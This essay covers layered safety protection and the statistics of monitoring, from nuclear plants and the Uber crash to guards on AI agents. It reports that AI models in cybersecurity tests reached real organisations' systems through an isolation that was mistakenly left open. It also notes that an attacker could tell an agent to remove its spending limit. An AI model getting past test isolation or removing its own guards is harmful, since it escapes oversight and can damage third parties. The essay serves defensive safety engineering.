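Nuclear power stations usually have three layers of this kind. The control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards its limits, the limitation system brings it back and keeps it running. If the plant still exceeds a safety limit, the shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

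Suppose the plant drifts out of its normal range ten times a year, the limitation system corrects nine of these drifts, and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. The plant then shuts down once a year instead of ten times, and fails to shut down when needed once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000. The second improvement is less certain, because the one case in ten that the limitation system fails to correct may be unusually difficult, and the shutdown system may fail more often in such cases. It is therefore safer to require the shutdown system to meet the target even if it had to respond to all ten drifts a year.

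Replacing the control system with AI can also increase the number of demands on the safety system, as the British engineering institution IET warns in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). If a new controller let the plant drift out of range 20 times a year, the rate of failed shutdowns would double even though the shutdown system had not changed. Engineers should therefore recheck the demand rate whenever they replace the model.

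The same three layers can protect a language-model agent that pays refunds to customers.

| Layer | Nuclear plant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Runs the plant | The language model decides which refunds to pay |
| Limitation | Corrects a drift and keeps the plant running | A second model and permission rules hold doubtful refunds for a person, while other refunds continue |
| Shutdown | Stops the reactor at a safety limit | The payment service blocks any payment that would take the day's total above 2,000 euros, and suspends the agent's access |

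The bottom layer only adds up payments, so engineers can test it thoroughly. It should run outside the agent's computer, under an account that the agent cannot change. Otherwise the agent could remove the limit, whether by mistake or because an attacker told it to.

A spending limit covers only one hazard, since an agent that never overspends can still send a customer's home address to a stranger. A rule that blocks messages to unknown recipients could be the bottom layer for that hazard. For bad advice to a customer, there may be no simple quantity to check, so protection depends on other models and on people. The IET recommends fixed rules around AI in many cases. For example, an assistant that approves requests may not approve safety-related activities without human oversight.

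### What the component and its guard share

The first estimate for the factory, 1 × 1/50 = 0.02 dangerous misses a year, assumed that the detector and the scanner fail independently. Now suppose that a fraction s of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner. The rate becomes

1 × [s + (1 − s) × 1/50].

If one miss in ten is shared, the rate of dangerous misses is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118 a year. The factory can then expect one about every eight and a half years instead of every fifty. Shared causes account for 0.1 of the 0.118, so halving the scanner's own misses lowers the rate only to 0.109, while halving the shared fraction lowers it to 0.069.

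Shared sensors are the most obvious reason for a detector and its guard to fail together. If they use the same camera, dirt on the lens affects both. A second camera on the same bracket helps against dirt, but a forklift that knocks the bracket will move both cameras. A laser scanner mounted elsewhere avoids both problems.

Components with separate sensors can still fail together if they rely on the same data. Models trained on the same images may learn the same mistakes. Components can also share errors in configuration data. If one floor plan defines the danger zone for both the detector and the scanner, an error in the plan puts the zone in the wrong place for both.

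A shared power supply can disable both devices at once. Engineers can give the scanner its own supply, or use brakes that need power to stay open, so that the arm stops when the power fails. Software has a similar problem when an agent and its monitor share a computer or account, because one crash or stolen password can disable both.

A shared specification is harder to find by inspecting the equipment. If the specification requires the system to detect people who are standing or walking, engineers may train the detector on upright people and set the scanner's beam at waist height. The detector and the scanner then both miss someone lying on the floor, even though they meet the specification.

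Developers can also share unwritten assumptions. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) recommends giving the guard a different kind of task as well as a different design. The main component follows its detailed requirements, while the guard checks a property taken directly from the safety argument for the whole system.

They illustrate this with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and both had known faults. The system chose the computer it rated as healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps.

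A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the warning computer ignored the device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers normally had better information. The monitor therefore measured independently, but its warning depended on whether the computers it was monitoring were judged to have failed. Investigators recommended that the device should always be able to trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby would also monitor how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

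Engineers can look for such links by tracing each of the guard's inputs, settings and power lines back to its source, and its output forward to the brake or switch. They should also disable the AI component in a test and confirm that the guard still works.

### When can the probabilities be multiplied?

Two fallible components may tend to fail in the same situations, so multiplying their failure rates can greatly underestimate how often both fail together. Littlewood and Rushby show that a similar multiplication is valid if one component is so simple that it may contain no relevant fault. They developed the idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The system's main channel had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second channel was hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel could shut down the reactor.

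Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, here the AI component, fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple guard is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The system can fail only if the AI component fails and the guard is imperfect. A cautious calculation treats an imperfect guard as failing whenever the AI component does. Whether the guard contains a fault is fixed by its design and doesn't vary with the difficulty of the input, so the probability that the AI component fails can be multiplied by the probability that the guard is imperfect. A guard's failure rate, by contrast, can be higher on difficult inputs.

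If the AI component fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the guard is imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 100 is the assessors' remaining doubt about the guard after examining its design, proofs and tests, not the rate at which the guard fails.

The bound has several conditions.

- The system must have a safe state, and the guard must be able to bring it there without help from the AI component.
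- Perfection must be plausible. The factory's scanner misses 1 person in 50, so it is certainly imperfect. That makes p_B equal to 1, and the bound gives no credit for the scanner. If assessors find a fault during the final tests of a guard, the claim of perfection is lost, and Littlewood and Rushby require a replacement.
- The guard must check the right property. A flawless program that enforces the wrong speed limit is not perfect in this sense.
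- The demands used to estimate p_A must resemble those in operation. If an attacker can make the AI component fail every time, p_A is 1 and the bound is just p_B.
- The two channels must share almost nothing, and assessors must account separately for what they do share.

For the last condition, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the probability of a cause that defeats both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. The bound becomes approximately

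C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. Adding this to the product in the example gives a total of 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels until p_A and p_B were each 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Once the product is much smaller than C, only better evidence about shared causes can support a stronger claim.

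Assessors are also unsure about p_A and p_B, and a discovery that lowers their confidence in one may lower it in the other. Littlewood and Povyakalo address this problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 percent confident that p_B is below the same figure, they can be at least 85 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a guard that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

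For a monitor on a component that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace p_A with the component's failure rate and C with the rate of failures caused by shared parts, such as sensors. The bound suits the geofence and the agent's spending limit much better than the self-driving car, because no one can plausibly claim that a guard is perfect if it has to recognise pedestrians with a trained model.

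### Which part needs the strictest development?

In the aircraft guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby discuss, designers can build a system that needs the highest assurance level, A, from a main component at the lower level C and a monitor at level A. The monitor gets more effort even though it does less, because it can still prevent harm if the AI component fails. If the monitor is faulty too, nothing else may prevent the harm, and the fault can stay hidden until the monitor has to act.

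Strict development is also more feasible for the guard, as long as the guard stays simple. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend keeping the critical parts small and separating them from the rest of the system, so that a fault elsewhere cannot interfere with them.

Intermediate layers can be developed to a lower level if the safety argument does not rely on them. The rule that slows the factory's arm makes emergency stops rarer, but the scanner still protects people if the rule fails, provided the rule cannot block the scanner's stop command. Any part that can block the command must be developed as strictly as the scanner, even if its main purpose is to reduce false alarms.

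Giving a guard the power to override other parts can itself be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The plane had rolled faster than 40 degrees per second, which a monitor was designed to treat as physically implausible, so the real roll rates registered as a failed data connection. The automatic reset that followed temporarily shut off the displays. The monitor worked as specified, so better programming would not have helped.

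Littlewood and Rushby assess missed failures and false interventions separately. They think a monitor can greatly reduce risk even if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is imperfect at catching failures. If a false intervention would be dangerous, the chance that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding them may have to be as low as 1 in a million. Engineers can accept a higher chance if tests show that false interventions are rare, or if the monitor's response is mild, such as a warning to the pilots.

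### The Uber accident of March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified the woman as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

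| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
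| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her for more than five seconds, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time her classification changed. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from marked crossings, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that guards use a simpler kind of perception that tracks objects without identifying them and keeps a safety margin around each. Such a guard would not have needed to classify her as a vehicle or a bicycle.

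The car had several other protections that might have helped. Volvo, its manufacturer, had fitted a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies regarded Volvo's and Uber's systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. But the British organisation Thatcham Research tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course, and the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before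 hitting it.

Uber's own software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before braking. The company had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It expected the operator to act in the meantime but gave her no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

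The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour if it had braked without the delay, when the software recognised the emergency about 22 metres from the point of impact. The calculation assumes braking at the software's own limit of 0.71 g, with a third of a second for the brakes to build up force.

The last protection was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the collision. It names the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. People are very poor at watching for rare failures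 in an automated system, and they tend to watch less closely as the system works better.

Uber had weakened this last layer about five months earlier by cutting the crew from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. Volvo's braking was switched off and Uber's own braking was delayed, so the car was close to arrangement 1, with one unsupervised person as the backup.

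Uber's later changes show that the technical obstacles were solvable. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, so that Volvo's system could stay on. It removed the one-second delay, kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and put a second person back in the car. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. When road tests resumed in December 2018, Uber limited them to 25 miles per hour, which gave every layer more time to work.

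## What should be recorded in operation to see whether a measure works?

The Uber car had an emergency brake and a safety operator, but the brake was switched off and the operator was not watching the road. Counting crashes would not have revealed either problem before the fatal crash, because a car can drive a long way without needing either safeguard. Engineers therefore need to record how each measure performs in operation, including during long periods when nobody gets hurt.

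### Five measurements

The table splits the question into five that engineers can answer from logs.

| Question | Log data for the factory's laser scanner | Log data for a refund agent's permission rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the measure present and active? | Power, bypass switch, result of a daily self-test | Version of the rules in use; payments that went round them |
| How often is it needed? | People in the arm's path whom the detector missed | Improper refunds that the agent tried to pay |
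| How often does it detect the problem? | Scanner readings, compared with video that someone checks later | Decisions of the rules, compared with a later audit of the accounts |
| Does the response succeed? | Time from detection to standstill; distance left to the person | Whether the payment stayed blocked |
| What new harm does it cause? | Injuries and damage from sudden stops | Customers wrongly refused, and how long they waited |

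The answers fit into one formula. Suppose the measure is needed D times a year. It is active in a share a of those cases, detects the problem in a share d of the cases in which it is active, and prevents the harm in a share r of the cases it detects. If it also causes N new harms a year of similar severity, the yearly number of harms is

D × (1 − a × d × r) + N.

With the factory's earlier figures (D = 1, d = 0.98 and r = 0.95), a scanner that is always on and causes no harm itself leaves a rate of 0.069 a year. If technicians have left the scanner bypassed in a tenth of the cases, the rate rises to 0.16, even though the scanner works as well as before.

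The share a is a share of dangerous situations, and it can differ greatly from the share of working hours. A scanner that is off only 2 percent of the time may be off during maintenance, when people work close to the arm. If half of the dangerous situations occur while it is off, a is 0.5 and the rate is 0.53 a year.

### Was the measure there at all?

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in tests that lacked a safeguard everyone involved believed was in place. The tests measured how well its models could break into computers. Each test gave a model a fictional target, and isolation from the internet was supposed to keep the attack inside the test. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models got into the systems of real organisations.

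Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One incident dates from January 2026, and the review that uncovered the problem began on July 23. The isolation was off during the affected runs, so a was zero and the isolation prevented nothing, regardless of how well it would have worked.

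The statement in the instructions recorded only what people intended. Better evidence would come from testing the connection itself, for example with a script that tries to reach an outside address before every run and logs the result. Anthropic says that carefully checking all access paths and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

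Finding the affected runs afterwards took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. This search missed a set of runs that also had access, which included the January incident. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A logged connection test for every run could have replaced much of this search.

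### Demands, responses and side effects

Chemical plants have long counted how often they need their protective measures. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the US-based Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists "challenges to protection layers" among its examples of near misses. When a relief valve opens and prevents an explosion, everything that should have kept the pressure down has already failed. Exposure should be recorded along with the count. Twelve scanner stops in a month are more worrying if people entered the arm's zone 500 times than if they entered it 5,000 times.

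Engineers can check the response by logging how long each step between detection and standstill takes. The factory's arm has 0.75 seconds to stop and normally takes 0.65. If the logged total rises to 0.73 over a year, perhaps because the brakes are wearing out, the factory can replace them before anyone is hurt.

People may also dismiss correct alarms. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some of these alarms as false, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A log should therefore record who closed each alarm and why, so that someone can check a sample of these decisions later.

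Operators can easily overlook new harm if they log only the harm that the measure is meant to prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A car can block a fire engine without hitting anything, so collision records can miss these incidents. The company will learn of many such cases only if firefighters and other outsiders have an easy way to report them.

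### Safety performance indicators

Engineers must also decide in advance which values should make them act. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires this. Its current edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard is built around the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers must attach safety performance indicators to the claims in this argument.

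Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain that a safety performance indicator needs a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair. The fact that a camera misses 1 percent of objects is not an indicator on its own, because whether 1 percent is good enough depends on the car's other sensors. How smoothly the car takes corners is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but it usually doesn't support a safety claim.

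Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor or unexpected activations of a fail-safe. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later lagging indicators. If fail-safe activations halve while collisions stay the same, the activations were probably a poor predictor of collisions.

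The standard also requires developers to link the data to the version of the component that produced them, and to consider after each software update whether the indicators need to change. Without the version number, a week of poor results from a new model can go unnoticed because it is averaged with a month of good results from the old one.

### One metre from a pedestrian

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car whose safety case claims that it will not hit pedestrians. A lesser, supporting claim is that the car keeps a gap of one metre. Violating the lesser claim usually hurts nobody, so engineers can learn from many violations before a collision happens. Violations that all come from one car mean something different from violations spread across the whole fleet.

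Suppose a company runs 200 cars, each driven 5,000 kilometres a month, and its safety case allows two violations per 10,000 kilometres. That is one violation a month per car and 200 a month for the fleet.

In March, one car has 12 violations and the others have one each on average. The fleet's total of 211 is within the ordinary chance variation of about 14 either way. But a sound car would almost never reach 12, so this one probably has a dirty or faulty sensor and should go to the workshop. If the company inspected every car with six or more violations, it would inspect a sound car only about once in eight months, provided that violations are independent.

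In June, the fleet has 300 violations, or 1.5 per car. Only about one car has six or more violations, so inspecting individual cars would reveal little. The total is far above what chance would explain, which suggests a fault that all the cars share, such as a software update that predicts pedestrians' movements badly, or an assumption in the safety case that no longer holds. The company might slow the whole fleet down while it looks for the cause.

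The same reasoning applies to rare, serious events. Koopman and Kane consider a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. When one occurs, nobody can tell from that car alone whether it is the one the safety case allowed for or part of a trend. The company has to check how far the whole fleet has driven and how many such incidents the fleet has already had.

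If the car measures the gap with its own perception system, it records no violation when it fails to see a pedestrian, however close it passes. The company can recalculate some of the gaps afterwards from raw sensor data with different software, or compare them with footage from street cameras.

Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while all its indicators show no problem. They propose a second set of indicators to test the first. One detects losses that occur without warning from any lower-level indicator, which means that the leading indicators are inadequate. Another detects when new violations arrive before engineers have finished analysing earlier ones of the same kind. A third detects violations that continue after the company has responded to them. They have not yet tested these indicators on a real fleet, but each needs only records that a company with ordinary indicators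 would already have.

### Finding failures that raised no alarm

The detection rate is the hardest of the five measurements to obtain, because the alarm log has no entry for a problem that the monitor missed. Engineers can look for missed problems in four ways.

In an **audit of unflagged cases**, people check a sample of the cases in which the monitor raised no alarm. A random sample finds little when misses are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, the monitor raised 1,089 alarms and missed 10 errors among the other 98,911 cases. Checking 1,000 of these at random would find 0.1 errors on average. If half of the missed errors were among the 2 percent of unflagged cases closest to the alarm threshold, checking 1,000 of those would find two or three. Auditors should still sample some of the remaining cases, or they will never find the errors that the monitor scored far below the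 threshold. They also need a complete list of cases to draw from, which Anthropic's first search lacked.

**Delayed ground truth** is a right answer that arrives after the decision. If a model classifies a pipe as free of corrosion from a photograph, inspectors may measure the wall at the next overhaul, two years later. The company can use that measurement to check the model only if it has kept the photograph, the model's output and the version number. The cases with known answers also tend to be a biased sample. If inspectors open only the pipes that the model flagged, they will find its false alarms but not its misses, so they also have to open some unflagged pipes.

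When correct answers are available for only a few outputs, a second model can estimate them for the rest. Suppose an automatic grader marks 4 percent of 10,000 outputs as wrong. People check 300 of those outputs and find 5 percent wrong, but the grader marked only 3 percent of the same 300 as wrong. The grader's estimate is therefore about 2 points too low, and the corrected estimate for all the outputs is 6 percent. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method from other researchers that combines the two kinds of label in a similar way to calculate a lower bound on the current risk, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. If the lower bound exceeds the tolerable risk, something is almost certainly wrong. A low bound does not prove that the system is safe, because the true risk may be well above it.

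In **shadow operation**, a second component receives the live inputs, but its outputs go only into a log. The factory could run a new people detector this way for a month and have someone look at every image where it disagrees with the old one. This is far quicker than checking all the images, but it can't reveal people both detectors miss. A new monitor can also run in shadow first, so that engineers can count its false alarms before it can stop production. Shadow operation is less informative for a component that chooses actions. If the shadow planner would have turned left and the car went straight on, the log does not show what would have happened after the turn.

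Engineers know the right answer in advance when they test a measure with **deliberately inserted faults**. They might push a dummy in dark overalls into the arm's zone 200 times over a year, at moments the operators do not expect. If the scanner responds 190 times, its detection rate on these tests is 95 percent. Engineers can also measure how quickly the arm stops in these tests. For a software agent, they can plant improper refund requests that direct the money to a dummy account. The log must mark planted cases so that nobody counts them as real demands. The measured detection rate may be too high, because people plant only the faults they have thought of.

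### Why fewer alarms can be bad news

A fall by half in the number of alarms does not by itself show that a company's AI component has improved. The table, which leaves out false alarms, shows two explanations that produce the same number of alarms.

| | Errors a month | Share caught | Alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| The component has become safer | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
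| The monitor has become blinder | 100 | 45% | 45 | 55 |

The number of missed errors differs by a factor of eleven. False alarms make the number of alarms even harder to interpret. When only 90 of 1,089 alarms are real, fixing a cause of false alarms can halve the total without any change in safety. The total may also fall because the component had less to do that month.

Planted faults will expose a monitor that has lost sensitivity, for example because someone raised its threshold. They may not help if a new version of the component makes more plausible errors, because the monitor could still catch 90 percent of the old, planted errors while missing the new ones. A company can detect this only by checking unflagged cases from the new version against correct answers, so it should repeat the audit after every major update of the component, even if it has not changed the monitor.

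### Does monitoring reduce risk?

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) that monitoring "primarily supports detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction". On this view, its value depends on whether an alarm reliably leads to a timely response, such as human review, restricted access or a return to an older version. This is consistent with the formula, since if nobody responds to the alarms, r is zero and the number of harms stays at D, even if the monitor detects everything.

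I think the argument is right about monitors that send alarms to a person or a report, but too general to cover monitors that directly trigger a fallback. The factory's scanner cuts the power itself, so it reduces the risk of the event it detects. Anthropic's measures include both kinds. Its review of old transcripts could not undo the break-ins, though it led to better isolation. The company has since added a classifier that reacts when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Engineers should count a monitor as a protective measure only if they have also measured its response.

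Reports of harm are an even weaker form of protection. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to an observable response or correction. The true fraction is probably higher, because companies may correct some problems without telling anyone. A company can easily check its own record by noting what it changed after each incident and whether the same kind of incident happened again.

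### Drift

A detection rate measured last year may no longer hold, for example because workers have new overalls, the lighting has changed or the component has been updated. Ziosi and colleagues point out that people also use general-purpose models differently as the models change, so a monitor's signals can become outdated and trigger the wrong response.

Two repeated tests help to locate the change. If engineers run the same recorded images through the system every month and the results get worse, something in the system has changed. If those results stay the same but people find more errors in this month's images, the factory has changed. It also helps to log simple properties of the inputs, such as average brightness, and to break down error rates by shift and location, because the factory-wide average can stay level while errors rise steadily on the night shift.

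Retraining on operating data can create a feedback loop. If the factory retrains its detector each month on the images that caused alarms, the detector improves on cases the monitor already catches, but the training data contains no examples of people whom both the detector and the monitor missed. Alarms become rarer, although the most dangerous errors remain. Adding images from audits of unflagged cases weakens the loop. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback loops, data drift and continuous updates among the factors that let failures spread through a system.

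### Duties after deployment

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use the systems or from other sources. Providers must follow a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. Under a 2026 amendment, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template for the plan.

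Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, according to the European Parliament, but the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. I expect Article 72 to have little practical effect before then. The article sets no minimum detection rate and does not require audits of unflagged cases, so a provider could collect a lot of data and still not know what its monitor misses.

Makers of medical devices have had similar duties for years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. They must also report a statistically significant rise in certain incidents that are not individually serious, which resembles reading the one-metre gap across a whole fleet.

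The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has non-binding guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer get planned changes to a model authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and how they could affect risk. The FDA recommends that it also cover monitoring in actual use. For example, a manufacturer could retrain a model that reads X-rays for a new type of scanner without a new application, as long as the plan covers that change and the model passes the plan's tests.

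## How much operating experience shows that a risk has fallen?

Without its laser scanner, the factory would average one dangerous miss a year. These misses would occur at random, so about 37 percent of years would have none. A first year without a dangerous miss is therefore weak evidence that the scanner helps. Three such years in a row are much stronger evidence, because the chance of that happening without the scanner is only about 5 percent.

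### The rule of three

The same reasoning works for any rare event. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that none of them fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the smaller this chance becomes. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5 percent:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A record of n trials without a failure rules out failure rates above about 3/n, in the sense that a system with a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate may be far lower. The bound holds only if the trials resemble real operation and someone notices every failure.

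Suppose auditors check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs that a monitor did not flag, and find no errors. Up to 3 in 1,000 of the unflagged outputs could still be wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, the monitor did not flag 98,911, so it could have missed nearly 300 errors. It caught 90, so the clean audit is compatible with a detection rate as low as 23 percent, although the true rate in the example was 90 percent.

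To support a claim that the failure rate is at most p, engineers need about 3/p trials without a failure.

| Claim | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| The factory's scanner misses at most 1 person in 50 | 150 tests |
| At most 1 unflagged output in 10,000 is wrong | 30,000 checked outputs |
| The factory has at most one dangerous miss in 50 years | 150 years |
| Driverless cars have at most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
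| They cause at most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| They cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The figures for cars come from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND. The limits are the 2013 rates for American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

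A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so it would very probably fail the test. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered a fleet that causes 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. It would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance. If the fleet were only 5 percent safer, it would need 215 billion miles. Human driving also changes during the test. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet could be safer than the average human driver at the start of the test but not at the end.

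### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

The aviation target comes from a rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure in a billion flight hours. The 3 billion hours in the table are about 340,000 years, so a thousand aircraft flying nonstop would take about 340 years to accumulate them.

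Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no statistical method avoids this problem. One method is to fix each bug found in testing and extrapolate the improvement. They applied it to a program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six versions. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in normal operation and the tests ran a thousand times faster.

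Redundancy doesn't make very low failure rates easier to confirm by testing. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can disprove independence at this level of reliability but never confirm it.

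They disliked both options they saw, which were to accept a more moderate target or to stop trying to prove by experiment that the target had been met. Western aviation regulators have chosen the second option for design faults. They require evidence of good development practice instead of a statistical demonstration, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). British nuclear regulators ask for both kinds of evidence, but usually for systems with more moderate targets.

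Adding a monitor to a driverless car can make the car safer, but Bishop and colleagues argue that it doesn't shorten the statistical demonstration of the car's safety. Nobody can know how well the monitor works for that particular car without testing the two together.

Engineers can still test a guard against a moderate target. If the factory ran 150 dummy tests without a miss, that would support the claim that its scanner misses at most 1 person in 50. Multiplying this figure by the detector's miss rate would again assume that the two fail independently, so the factory should include in its tests as many as possible of the situations in which the detector has missed someone.

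### Combining tests with prior confidence

The rule of three uses only the test record, but engineers usually know more about a system. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and then update the prior with the results. However, a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer can depend heavily on parts of the prior that someone chose for convenience.

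Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only what engineers can defend. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, engineers state their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. The method considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a less strict limit p is at least

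θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the least favourable case, all the remaining doubt is concentrated at the limit p, because a system that barely misses the requirement is hard to tell from one that meets it.

If engineers are 90 percent confident that a car causes a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That is a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. A car with the human death rate would have a 47 percent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while a car with a hundredth of that rate would almost certainly do so. The clean record therefore roughly halves the engineers' original 10 percent doubt. If they had initially been only 10 percent confident, they would need 476 million miles.

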